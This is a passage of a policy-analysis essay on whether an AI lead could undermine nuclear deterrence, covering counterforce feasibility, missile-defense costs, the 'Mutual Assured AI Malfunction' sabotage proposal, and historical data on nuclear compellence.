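The argument requires that enough weapons survive an attack, that retaliation takes few resources, and that it does more damage than the attacker will accept. Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, explains that nuclear weapons suit retaliation because they are small enough to hide, they get past most defenses, and failing to destroy even a few of them could be catastrophic for the attacker.

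Charles Glaser adds in Gavin's *Book Review Roundtable*, a collection of essays on Jervis's book, that destroying between tens and a few hundred targets would essentially bring down a society. The Cold War superpowers each deployed roughly 10,000 strategic warheads. If 100 surviving warheads are enough to deter, an attacker has to destroy more than 99 percent of a 10,000-warhead arsenal, but only a little over half of a 200-warhead one. A small force can therefore deter as well as a large one only if it is much better hidden, or if the attacker is unwilling to lose even a few cities.

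Waltz thought that even a small chance of such a loss would deter any state. Press writes that almost all nuclear-armed governments have wanted more certainty than that for their own forces. American behavior in 1962 is a reason to agree with those governments. According to the National Interest review, the United States would probably have invaded Cuba if it had not settled with the Soviet Union, even though it believed some of the Soviet missiles there would be ready to fire.

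### Why nuclear rivals kept competing

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that the superpowers kept racing because their arsenals were never permanently secure. If they had been, relative strength would not have mattered and the superpowers would have had little reason to race. States protect their weapons by hardening them, hiding them or building many of them, and better technology can defeat hardening and hiding. In the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), Lieber and Press estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened missile silo in 1985 and has about a 90 percent chance today. During parts of the Cold War, the United States also followed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol.

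Soviet leaders worried about this. Austin Long, another contributor to the roundtable, cites a 1980s memorandum in which a senior Soviet defense adviser estimated that the country's land-based missile force could hit only 80 targets in retaliation, when planners wanted 200. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, blamed the country's lag in computers, saying that American children played with them while the Soviet defense ministry didn't have one in every office. Long concludes that mutual vulnerability can come and go as technology changes.

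*Just Like Yesterday?* (2023), a review of four books by critics of Jervis's theory, finds that the critics all still accept that nuclear weapons make major war less likely. Lieber and Press also accept that a country with considerable resources can keep its forces survivable, though at high cost. Glaser replies that a state can compete to preserve its own ability to retaliate without trying to disarm its rival.

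The Soviet case supports both sides. The American lead in computing made the Soviet Union doubt its own deterrent, even though it had thousands of warheads. But even by the adviser's gloomy estimate, the Soviets would still have destroyed 80 targets, a catastrophe for the United States.

### What a disarming strike would have to do

A counterforce strike is an attack meant to destroy an opponent's nuclear forces before it can use them. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a large lead in AI could make such a strike feasible by the mid-2030s. The attacker would have to destroy silos, submarines and mobile launchers almost simultaneously. It would also have to prevent launch on warning, in which the victim fires its missiles before the attacker's arrive, and intercept any missiles that survived the strike.

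Silos are the easiest targets to find because they don't move. Suppose a country has 200 silos, and each incoming warhead has a 90 percent chance of destroying its target. On average, 20 silos would survive an attack with one warhead per silo, 2 would survive an attack with two per silo, and 0.2 would survive an attack with three. Even with three, there is an 18 percent chance that at least one silo survives. Attackers used to be limited to two missile warheads per target, because the explosions could destroy later warheads on their way in. Press says that better accuracy has greatly reduced this problem.

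Better accuracy also lets smaller warheads destroy the same targets. The distance at which an explosion destroys a target grows with the cube root of its power, so a warhead that lands twice as close on average needs only one-eighth the power. Pimpale thinks this could reduce a counterforce strike's death toll from millions to tens of thousands, which would make leaders less reluctant to order one.

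Destroying a silo achieves nothing if its missile has already launched. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China, but one fired from a submarine on a low path could cover 2,000 kilometers in ten minutes. Pimpale's longer paper, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, estimates that leaders would need more than 15 minutes to assess a warning and order retaliation. A cyberattack on the warning system might delay them further.

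But an attacker can't test its malware on the real network without risking discovery, and a test could look like the start of a war. Killing the leaders might not prevent retaliation either. British missile submarines carry a letter that may contain the prime minister's orders for what to do if an attack destroys the country. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a semi-automatic system that could authorize retaliation if the country's leaders were dead, and Russia may still be able to use it.

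### Can AI find submarines and mobile launchers?

Submarines are the hardest targets to find. Pimpale suggests using radar satellites to detect the faint wake that a moving submarine sometimes leaves on the surface. Laser satellites could detect even stationary submarines as deep as 200 meters, though only in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow the submarines the satellites found.

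Seawater blocks most radar, so searchers rely mainly on sound, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) adds that underwater drones have limited power and trouble communicating, which makes it hard for them to track a submarine in real time.

Sanchez, in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. Only the use of AI to analyze passive sonar, which listens without sending out a signal, offered a real but modest improvement. Sanchez concludes that none of these technologies meaningfully threatens submarines that are hard to find today in the near term. This is good evidence against a sudden breakthrough with known sensors, but weaker evidence about the 2030s, when AI might have helped invent new kinds of sensors.

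Stefanick (2025) points out in *Undersea nuclear forces* that the sensors and drones used to track submarines can also protect them from trackers. Russian and Chinese submarines generally stay fairly close to home, where their navies could watch for foreign drones. A navy can also confuse searchers by playing recorded submarine noise through underwater speakers.

Russia and China keep their mobile launchers, which are large trucks that carry missiles, in garrisons in peacetime but would disperse them in a crisis, so Pimpale considers a surprise attack the most feasible kind. AI could search satellite images for the trucks far faster than human analysts can, but a truck can move after the satellite has seen it. At 60 kilometers an hour, it can drive 10 kilometers during a ten-minute missile flight, so it could be anywhere the roads allow within an area of about 300 square kilometers. The attacker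 would have to keep watching the truck and redirect the missile in flight, or destroy the whole area.

Countermeasures such as hanging nets over roads, building tunnels or driving the trucks faster can be cheap for the defender. If the defender adds 900 convincing decoys to 100 real launchers, the attacker has to watch and perhaps destroy 1,000 vehicles. Better AI might recognize the decoys, but Fetter and Sankaran (2024) note in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* that emerging technologies could also give defenders new ways to deceive.

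Small chances of failure add up when an attacker has to destroy every weapon. Suppose the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 100 mobile launchers and a 95 percent chance of sinking each of five submarines. If each attempt succeeds or fails independently, the attacker has a 37 percent chance of destroying all the launchers, and only a 28 percent chance of destroying all the launchers and submarines. A single surviving submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

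### What it would cost to stop the remaining missiles

With good missile defense, a country could strike first without destroying all of its enemy's weapons, because it could intercept the ones fired back. Pimpale reports that the United States has only 44 interceptors for defending against long-range missiles, each with a 55 percent chance of hitting. Firing four at each missile would stop about 96 percent of them, but the 44 interceptors would then be enough for only 11 missiles. Winter-Levy says the United States is considering spending around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

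The cost-exchange ratio is what one side must spend to cancel one dollar of the other side's spending. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the ratio is 10:1 against missile defense. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the missile's price stayed the same, stopping a dollar's worth of missiles would cost 10 cents. A leader could then add interceptors more cheaply than its rival could add missiles.

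The example does not account for interceptors that miss. The table shows the cost of stopping a $1 million missile if each interceptor had today's 55 percent chance of hitting.

| Price of an interceptor | One interceptor (55% stopped) | Four interceptors (96% stopped) | Nine interceptors (99.9% stopped) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $10 million | $40 million | $90 million |
| $1 million | $1 million | $4 million | $9 million |
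| $100,000 | $100,000 | $400,000 | $900,000 |

At $100,000 each, the nine interceptors needed for near-certainty cost almost as much as the missile. If the missile also releases one decoy that the interceptors can't distinguish from the warhead, the defender needs nine more, which raises the cost to $1.8 million. The decoy is much cheaper than those nine interceptors. More accurate interceptors would help the leader. If each had a 90 percent chance of hitting, three would be enough for each target.

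The $100,000 price for an interceptor is the most doubtful assumption. It requires a 100-fold reduction from $10 million, but the same article forecasts that AI could cut the cost of military hardware by a factor of about ten. An interceptor would then cost about $1 million, as much as the missile. In the longer version, Pimpale expects reductions of several orders of magnitude.

He bases his case on how much aerospace companies spend on work that AI could do. At Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, two American launch companies, 28 to 48 percent of spending goes to research and development, and another 21 or 22 percent goes to sales and administration. The remaining 31 to 51 percent pays for making and launching the products. If AI made all the research and office work free, the companies' costs would fall by roughly half to two-thirds, far short of the 99 percent cut needed for a 100-fold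 reduction.

Some of the remaining costs could fall too. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000 even though its parts may cost only a few thousand. Most of the price covers research and testing, spread over few units. Automating that research and building many more units would make each one cheaper. Pimpale expects larger savings on military products, because they involve more paperwork and employees with security clearances.

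But somebody still has to buy materials, run factories and test the hardware. AI might design a hundred interceptors in a day, but engineers would still have to fly some to learn which work. Pimpale acknowledges that experiments would eventually limit progress. His software forecast already looks too cautious. He expected AI to complete multi-day tasks alone in the early 2030s, but AI agents in 2026 often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. That makes rapid improvement in design more plausible, but it doesn't remove the physical limits.

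Pimpale's most ambitious proposal is to put about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. They would cost $10 billion at $100,000 each or $1 trillion at $10 million each, before launch costs. They might hit missiles soon after liftoff, before the missiles release their decoys, but at any moment most of the interceptors would be over the wrong part of the Earth.

His example also assumes that the rival's costs don't fall. If the rival's AI lets it build missiles for $100,000, the leader loses most of its cost advantage. Pimpale expects Russia to use open-weight models several years behind the best ones. AISI estimates that open-weight models are only four to six months behind at hacking, so the gap could be smaller, though the lag in engineering may differ. The rival can also avoid missile defenses. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could supposedly travel thousands of miles,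 and other states could try to smuggle weapons into the leader's territory.

### How certain would an attacker need to be?

Winter-Levy and Lalwani think the attacker's greatest problem would be gaining enough confidence that a strike would work. Suppose an American president had an AI system that appeared to have located every Chinese nuclear weapon. The president would have to trust that it had correctly identified every decoy, and nobody could rehearse the attack against the real targets. If the system had made a mistake, the surviving weapons might destroy several American cities.

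But attackers might not insist on near-certainty. Some strategists favor damage limitation, which means reducing the harm from a nuclear war even when a state can't prevent all of it. To them, losing two cities is very different from losing 20. A government that already expects a nuclear attack might therefore strike first with a plan it would reject in peacetime.

Rivals also become vulnerable, Winter-Levy says, if AI creates new military advantages faster than they can adapt, and very fast AI progress would make this more likely. Pimpale estimates that a country with a sufficient lead would need two to five years to build a disarming capability. Rivals would probably notice thousands of new satellites in time to respond with more missiles, decoys or sabotage of the leader's AI projects, but they might not notice that the leader had become much better at analyzing images it already collected.

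Uncertainty about such hidden progress could be dangerous in itself. A government that fears losing its deterrent might adopt launch on warning or let junior officers authorize retaliation, and both make accidental nuclear war more likely. Horowitz expects governments that doubt their second-strike capability to take more risks with AI in their nuclear systems.

For now, the evidence suggests that large nuclear powers can preserve their deterrents if they keep adapting, but small ones are more exposed. Lieber and Press expect better sensors and weapons to widen the gap between strong and weak nuclear states. A country with two submarines and 20 launchers has less room for mistakes than one with hundreds of missiles, and it may not be able to afford many more of either.

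### What this means for states without nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons have equalized power only among the few states that own them and, less reliably, the allies those states protect. A country with neither its own nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally can't threaten nuclear retaliation.

An ally's nuclear protection is less reliable than a country's own weapons because the protector has to risk its own cities for someone else's. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank, says some observers worry that threats to second-strike forces are making such protection even less reliable. The effect of an AI lead would depend on who had it. If the protector could use its lead to disarm the ally's enemy, its promise to defend the ally would be more believable, because keeping it would put its own cities at less risk. If a rival could use its lead to disarm the protector, the ally could no longer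 rely on that promise, even though it had lost no weapons of its own.

A state that distrusts its protector could try to build nuclear weapons. Waltz thought even poor states could easily build small, survivable forces by hiding bombs and delivering them by truck or boat. But a new arsenal usually starts small, which makes it the easiest kind for an AI leader to destroy. Rivals might also attack the program before it produced a bomb. So the countries that most need a new deterrent against an AI leader could have the most trouble getting one that lasts.

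## Can a weaker state deter an AI leader by threatening retaliation or sabotage?

A weaker state can probably deter an AI leader from minor coercion by threatening to retaliate, and can probably slow the leader's AI project by sabotaging it. Neither is likely to stop a leader that expects AI to make it dominant, unless the weaker state is willing to risk a major war.

A weaker state could threaten to retaliate after an attack or to sabotage the leader's AI development before one. For example, if the leader shut off a neighbor's electricity, the neighbor could retaliate by halting exports of a metal the leader needs. A credible threat to do this might prevent the attack, which is called deterrence by punishment. The neighbor could also wreck the power supply of the data center where the leader is training its next model, to make sure the leader can never attack. Threatening such sabotage is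 a form of deterrence by denial.

In *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), David Abecassis lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. The first three rows of this table mostly cover them. The fourth row matters because the leader's AI could take away the weaker state's means of doing harm.

| What must hold | Retaliation after an attack | Sabotage before a breakthrough |
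|---|---|---|
| The weaker state can do enough damage | The harm must exceed what the leader gains by attacking | The damage must stop the project or delay it for a long time |
| It can tell when to act | It must know that an attack happened and who did it | It must judge progress inside someone else's data centers |
| The leader believes the threat | The leader must expect a response even though the harm is already done | The leader must expect the weaker state to risk war before anyone has attacked it |
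| It keeps the means | Its weapons or trade leverage must survive the leader's attack | It must be able to reach the project until the breakthrough |

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes the best-known version of the sabotage strategy. It calls the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked.

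The main worry in *Superintelligence Strategy* is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people and a lead of a few months grows into a gap that rivals can't close. The leader might then dominate its rivals, or lose control of its superintelligence and endanger everyone. The paper argues that rivals would rather sabotage the project than wait, because no promise from the leader could reassure them. If each side can see and damage the other's projects, both have a reason to hold back.

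The sabotage would follow an escalation ladder, from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centers, and finally hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting low gives the other side a chance to back down. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* gives the example of a government secretly hiring criminals to cut a data center's fiber-optic cables. The most extreme step it lists is a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, which would destroy electronics across much of the United States.

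Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that sabotage would be easy, because frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers so large and hot that they are hard to put underground. Most AI companies also have lax security, and the supply chains for the best chips are so fragile that powerful states could block them for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and effort that the leader would rather spend on research.

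### Seeing the breakthrough in time

Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* points out that a nuclear attack is hard to miss, whereas a country might develop advanced AI in hidden data centers or spread the work over many small ones. Even if the country worked in the open, a rival might not be able to tell how dangerous the AI was. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge.

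Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies already spy on rival AI projects, and that under most projections a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which is long enough to respond. They also expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept inspections. But Abecassis had already pointed out that this argument is circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat and a believable threat to get the inspections. He thinks the state could escape this problem only by threatening something else, such as targets with no clear link to dangerous AI.

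Satellites can spot a large data center under construction, so rivals will probably know roughly how much computing power a leader has. They will find it much harder to learn what the computers are doing. Pruet and colleagues warn that a discovery made inside a small data center may be practically impossible to see from outside.

### Drawing the line

Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. Abecassis thinks this is dangerously late, because AI that can do such research may soon lead to a decisive weapon. There would also be no obvious moment to act. If AI does 40 percent of a laboratory's research one year, 60 percent the next and 80 percent the year after, no single increase looks like a reason to start a war. A model trained to write better software also gets better at AI research, even if nobody intended it to, and developers can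 keep improving it after training.

He would rather draw the line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large data centers. Both are easier to monitor, but drawing the line there would require states to forgo or delay many of the benefits of advanced AI.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise red line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and rivals seem unwilling to test the threshold. A state could also reveal its limits by starting with mild sabotage. This argument works well for dramatic steps, such as taking down a power grid. It is less convincing for research that advances a little every week, since the side doing the research can always convince itself that the next step is still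 acceptable. A vague line also makes it easier to start a war by mistake.

### Whether sabotage would work

Abecassis doubts that sabotage can do more than delay a project. Developers who discover tampering in a model can restore an earlier copy. The Stuxnet attack probably affected only 11 percent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached, and a leader's AI hardware may be of several types and spread across many places. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, American and Chinese teams regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both sides kept going, but more slowly. Those exercises are a small sample, and their results depend on what the organizers assumed about sabotage.

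Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a determined leader might continue despite the threat. They think MAIM would still help, because the leader would have to spend money and time on protection, and its refusal to negotiate would show rivals its intentions. They advise states not to harden AI projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation.

Staying vulnerable to sabotage would be a lot for the leader to accept, because weak security would expose its most valuable models to thieves as well as rival governments. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that strong security is also dangerous, because if projects become very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, rivals can threaten them only with missiles.

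### Whether anyone would believe the threat

Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that a rival would carry out its threat, because the AI leader can threaten the rival in return. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review said that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's government might decide that it would rather risk American domination than nuclear war, especially if it was unsure that superintelligence would bring domination. Most governments today regard training an AI model as normal but would consider bombing a data center outrageous.

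Hendrycks and Khoja answer that norms change. Mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930, and governments that understand superintelligence may come to see a race for it as an act of war. That could make sabotage easier to justify, but the attacker would still have to survive the response. Their argument works better for cyberattacks that nobody can trace. They note that sabotage can deter even if the victim never learns who did it, because it only has to make the project likely to fail. Retaliation, by contrast, deters only if the leader knows who is punishing it and for which actions.

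### The nuclear analogy

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr criticized the comparison with nuclear deterrence in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). A state can protect its cities from nuclear retaliation by not starting a nuclear war. But if it halts its AI project under threat of sabotage, it loses about as much as it would from the sabotage itself, so it may as well continue and hope the project survives.

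*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts a related difference in mathematical terms. In its model of a nuclear standoff, striking first is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than

(*I* + (1 − *p*) × *D*) / *p*

Here *p* is the chance of destroying the opponent's weapons before it can retaliate, *D* is the damage if the attempt fails, and *I* is the cost of trying. If *D* is 1,000 and *I* is 10, the prize must be worth 1,020 to justify a first strike when *p* is 50 percent, and 9,100 when *p* is 10 percent. Raising *D* raises the required prize, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. In the model's race for advanced AI, *D* drops out of the equation because the catastrophe is an AI accident that harms everyone, and a state can't make one less likely by holding back when its rival can still cause it.

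Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics wrongly judge MAIM by the standard of nuclear deterrence, which relies on retaliation. MAIM instead relies on preemption, as in the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear program. They also want MAIM to last only for some years, until states can reach an agreement they can verify.

The Iranian example suggests that sabotage can delay a project by years. But the United States is far stronger than Iran, so it had less to fear from a response than a weaker state sabotaging an AI leader would. Sabotage would also waste the billions of dollars the leader spent on its project, but that loss is small compared with the value of world dominance. To make halting clearly better for the leader than racing, the weaker state would have to threaten retaliation as well as sabotage, and accept the risk of escalation.

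Delaney puts the likelihood of MAIM at about 25 percent, taking the United States as the leader. This is the product of three estimates. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China would set American AI back by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. These estimates are one researcher's judgment, but they show how someone can find every step of the argument more likely than not and still expect the whole to fail.

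### When striking early looks better than waiting

Pruet and colleagues compare two ways AI could improve as states invest more in it. If the gains are gradual, a state permanently behind has little reason to attack, because an attack would harm it more than falling a little further behind would. If the gains are sudden and give the leader a decisive advantage, waiting could be worse for the weaker state than going to war.

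Suppose the weaker state counts its losses in points. If it strikes the leader's project, it loses 20 points from retaliation and lost trade, and has a 50 percent chance of preventing the breakthrough. It would lose 10 points from the breakthrough if gains are gradual and 80 if they are sudden. With sudden gains, it expects to lose 80 points by waiting and 20 + 0.5 × 80 = 60 by striking.

| Situation | Expected loss from waiting | Expected loss from striking | Better choice |
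|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual gains | 10 | 25 | Wait |
| Sudden gains | 80 | 60 | Strike |
| Sudden gains, and the leader's retaliation raises the cost of a strike to 50 | 80 | 90 | Wait |
| Sudden gains, and hardening cuts a strike's chance of success to 20% | 80 | 84 | Wait |
| Sudden gains, and a 60% chance that the leader won't abuse its advantage | 32 | 36 | Wait |

A rival gains from a strike when the strike's chance of success, multiplied by the loss the rival expects from the breakthrough, is greater than what it would lose by striking. The leader can therefore discourage a strike by threatening severe retaliation, protecting its project or convincing rivals that it will show restraint.

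Protecting data centers is risky while the work is under way. Suppose the leader is moving its data centers underground, so that a strike would have a 50 percent chance of success this year but only 20 percent next year. A weaker state that sees this has a reason to strike now. This helps explain why experts give opposite advice. MAIM's supporters warn against hardening, while *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes deterring conflict by making AI infrastructure more resilient. Resilient infrastructure may well be safer once it exists, but the leader has to finish building it before rivals decide to attack.

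Patell and Guest model a game between a leader and a rival in which only the leader knows whether it would respect the rival's sovereignty after gaining a decisive advantage. The leader can signal its intentions before the rival decides whether to start a preventive conflict. With the numbers in the table, the rival waits if it thinks the leader is more than 50 percent likely to respect its sovereignty. Delaney finds it hard to imagine a signal that would still bind a leader once nobody could punish it. He raises the possibility of building the leader's AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block attempts to create a replacement without that safeguard.

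A weaker state that can copy the leader's AI has less to fear from waiting, so theft can be an alternative to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja give the example of Russia, which has a weak AI industry. If Russia lost hope of both disrupting the leader's project and stealing the results, it might prefer outright war.

Before the breakthrough happens, a state also has to judge which of the two cases it is in. Pruet and colleagues think a state is less likely to attack if it believes it has time to respond, while uncertainty about an imminent advantage makes preventive war more attractive. AI may advance suddenly in one field, such as hacking, and slowly in others, so a rival could mistake a narrow advance for a general one.

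### Punishments short of nuclear war

Most countries have no nuclear weapons and can't reach a data center in the United States or China with missiles. They can still threaten to cut off trade, withhold materials or launch cyberattacks. Suppose a middle power could cost the leader $200 billion, and the leader thinks there is a 50 percent chance that it would carry out the threat. The threat should deter demands worth less than $100 billion to the leader, such as special treatment for its companies. The same threat would hardly matter to a leader that expected to control a world economy of more than $100 trillion a year.

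The Netherlands has unusual leverage because the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. If the Netherlands banned their export, new chip factories would stall, but chips already in data centers would keep running. A ban would therefore work better as slow sabotage before a breakthrough than as retaliation afterward. ASML also depends on American parts, which the United States could withhold in response.

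China showed in 2025 that withholding materials can work. In October it announced broad controls on exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, electronics and weapons. Within weeks, the United States agreed to cut some tariffs and suspend a new export rule, and China suspended the controls for a year. But China dominates rare earth processing and has a huge economy that helps it withstand American pressure. Few middle powers have either advantage. The dispute was also over trade terms, which matter less to a government than its survival or a chance at dominance.

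Better AI may also weaken this kind of leverage. Pruet and colleagues report that researchers are using AI to produce rare earths more efficiently and to look for substitutes. As a precedent, they cite the Haber-Bosch process, which let Germany keep producing ammunition in the First World War after Britain's blockade cut off the Chilean saltpeter it had used to make explosives.

A middle power's hackers might get into poorly run hospitals and companies in the leading country even if they couldn't get into its AI laboratories. Small attacks would do too little harm to change the policy of a government that wanted a decisive advantage, and attacks large enough to change it could provoke a military response.

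### What states did and said in 2026

On March 1, 2026, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from another strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. Kahn (2026) reports that the attacks forced all three offline and disrupted banking and payments. Georgia Tech calls this the first time a country had deliberately targeted commercial data centers in wartime. Iran threatened 18 American companies on March 31 and two days later claimed to have hit an Oracle data center in Dubai and an Amazon one in Bahrain, according to IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026).

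The strikes support the claim that data centers are easy to damage. They are weaker evidence that threatening data centers deters anyone, since Iran was still fighting a month after the first strikes. Iran was already under attack, so it had less to lose by escalating than a country at peace would. Its targets were also in the Gulf, within range of its drones. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centers may increasingly attract adversaries that want to harm their rivals. A leader that trains its models abroad may put them within reach of countries that cannot strike its own territory.

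American experts are also discussing how the United States might stop China. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene to keep China from developing artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at a wide variety of tasks). It also advises preparing to steal the technology if China gets it first. Wilkins's *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (2026) presents the report as a call to consider bombing Chinese data centers, though the report's published recommendations on intervention call only for an exercise. Chinese officials can read this advice, and although it isn't government policy, it could strengthen their case for preparing sabotage.

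The two governments have also begun to talk about AI. Their leaders discussed it in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, according to CNAS. Each side could use the channel to explain what it would treat as a bid for dominance, so that neither would have to guess.

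## Does beating an opponent's defenses let a leader impose its will?

A leader that beats an opponent's defenses can destroy what it wants, but this is often not enough to change the opponent's behavior, because people who have lost a war can still refuse to cooperate. The leader can try to coerce them with threats, which often fails, or take over the country and govern it, which is expensive. AI could make governing it much cheaper, but some of the costs would remain.

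### What a victory is worth

A leader that fights for a demand and then has to enforce it gains

*V* − *F* − (*c* × *T*)

Here *V* is the value of the demand, *F* is the cost of fighting, *c* is the yearly cost of control and *T* is the number of years that control lasts. Suppose the demand is worth $500 billion, the war costs $100 billion and control costs $50 billion a year. If the leader has to keep control for more than eight years, its total costs exceed the value of the demand.

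The leader could stay for ten years before losing money if AI made the war free, and for 16 years if AI instead halved the yearly cost of control. The offense-defense balance mainly affects the cost of the war, *F*, so even a huge advantage in attack may do little for a leader that faces a long occupation.

A leader can achieve some aims without controlling its opponent. It can bomb a weapons factory and leave, though the damage lasts only until the opponent rebuilds. A successful threat takes the least effort, because the leader gets what it wants without a war or an occupation.

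### Why compelling is harder than deterring

The economist Thomas Schelling distinguished compellence (making an opponent act) from deterrence (keeping an opponent from acting). Suppose a government warns its neighbor not to cross a river. The neighbor can comply by doing nothing, and can say it never planned to cross. If the government instead orders the neighbor to leave land the neighbor already holds, the government has to set a deadline, and the neighbor has to retreat in public.

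The neighbor may also fear that giving in will invite another demand. An AI leader would find this fear especially hard to calm if its advantage were still growing, because it could demand more next year at less risk.

People also tend to fight harder to keep what they have than to gain something new. The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann give this as one reason the target of a demand is usually more determined than the state making it, according to *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, a review of their book by Perkovich (2017).

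### How often nuclear states got their way

Nuclear weapons are the best historical test of whether enormous destructive power makes others obey. Sechser and Fuhrmann collected 210 cases from 1918 to 2001 in which one state demanded a change from another and threatened military force. They counted a threat as successful if the target complied before the challenger used force. Nuclear-armed states succeeded 10 times, or 20 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for states without nuclear weapons. The success rate of nuclear-armed states was 16 percent when the target had no nuclear weapons.

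An earlier paper, Sechser and Fuhrmann's *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), offers an explanation. Threats work best when the challenger could seize what it wants by force, and when carrying out the threat would do it little harm. Nuclear weapons meet neither condition. A state can't use a bomb to seize a province or a terrorist it wants extradited, and if it used one to extort something, it would face outrage, sanctions and perhaps a new group of nuclear-armed enemies.

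An AI leader's weapons might be better suited to coercion than nuclear weapons are. Drones could help troops seize territory, and hackers could shut down a country's banks for an hour, restore them and threaten to do it again. The nuclear record may therefore make coercion by an AI leader look harder than it would be.

Three of the ten successes behind the 20 percent figure are the same event, in which the United States, Britain and France all threatened the Serbs into withdrawing heavy artillery from Sarajevo. Counting it once leaves 8 successes in 48 threats, or 17 percent. But some of the failures ended well for the challenger. Iraq ignored the demand to leave Kuwait in 1990 and Argentina ignored the demand to leave the Falkland Islands in 1982, but both lost the territory in the wars that followed.

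### The dispute over selection

The success rate of threats can mislead because of a selection effect: the easiest targets may never be threatened. Suppose a leader wants something from ten countries. Six expect to lose a confrontation and give in without being threatened. The leader threatens the other four, and one complies. A researcher who counts only threats will find a success rate of 25 percent, although the leader got its way with seven of the ten countries.

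Matthew Kroenig, Miriam Krieger and Hans Noel found a related effect in Sechser and Fuhrmann's own data (*Why nuclear superiority matters for compellence*, Good Authority, 2014). They counted both how often states could have threatened one another and how often they did.

| Measure | Nuclear-armed states | Other states |
|---|---|---|
| Threats that worked, 1918–2001 | 20% | 32% |
| Threats that worked, since 1945 | 20% (10 of 49) | 23% (16 of 69) |
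| Territorial disputes that brought concessions, 1919–1995 | 35% | 36% |
| Threats per opportunity | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 16,000 |
| Successful threats per opportunity | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 69,000 |

Threats by nuclear-armed states succeeded 20 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for other states, but most of that gap disappears when only threats made after 1945 are counted. The gap is therefore weak evidence that nuclear weapons make threats less effective. Nuclear-armed states also succeeded about 14 times as often per opportunity to make a threat, because they made far more threats.

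That last comparison exaggerates what the weapons themselves achieve. Most pairs of non-nuclear states are far apart and have nothing to fight over, so few of their opportunities to threaten each other are real. The United States, which made 17 of the 49 threats, also had a powerful conventional military and interests all over the world.

Kroenig and his colleagues argue more convincingly that the same countries behaved differently depending on their opponent. In the data, nuclear-armed states never tried to compel a state with a larger arsenal. But that finding depends on what counts as a threat. Downes and Glaser, in *Compelling with the Bomb?*, include the Soviet demands of 1958 and 1961 that Western troops leave West Berlin, made when the Soviet Union was the weaker nuclear power.

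Kyle Beardsley, a political scientist at Duke University, raises another problem in Trager, Beardsley and colleagues' *Roundtable XI-15* (2020). Stronger states tend to demand more. A state might ask for fishing rights and succeed half the time, then acquire better weapons, ask for a province and still succeed half the time. It is getting far more, even though its success rate hasn't changed. Beardsley adds that ambitious states may be the ones that build nuclear weapons, which makes it hard to know how they would have done without the weapons.

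Downes and Glaser think both camps have mostly been counting the wrong thing. Of the 50 threats that nuclear-armed states made, only six involved any threat to use nuclear weapons. Looking at other cases too, they find ten real nuclear threats, of which three succeeded:

- The United States demanded Japan's surrender in 1945.
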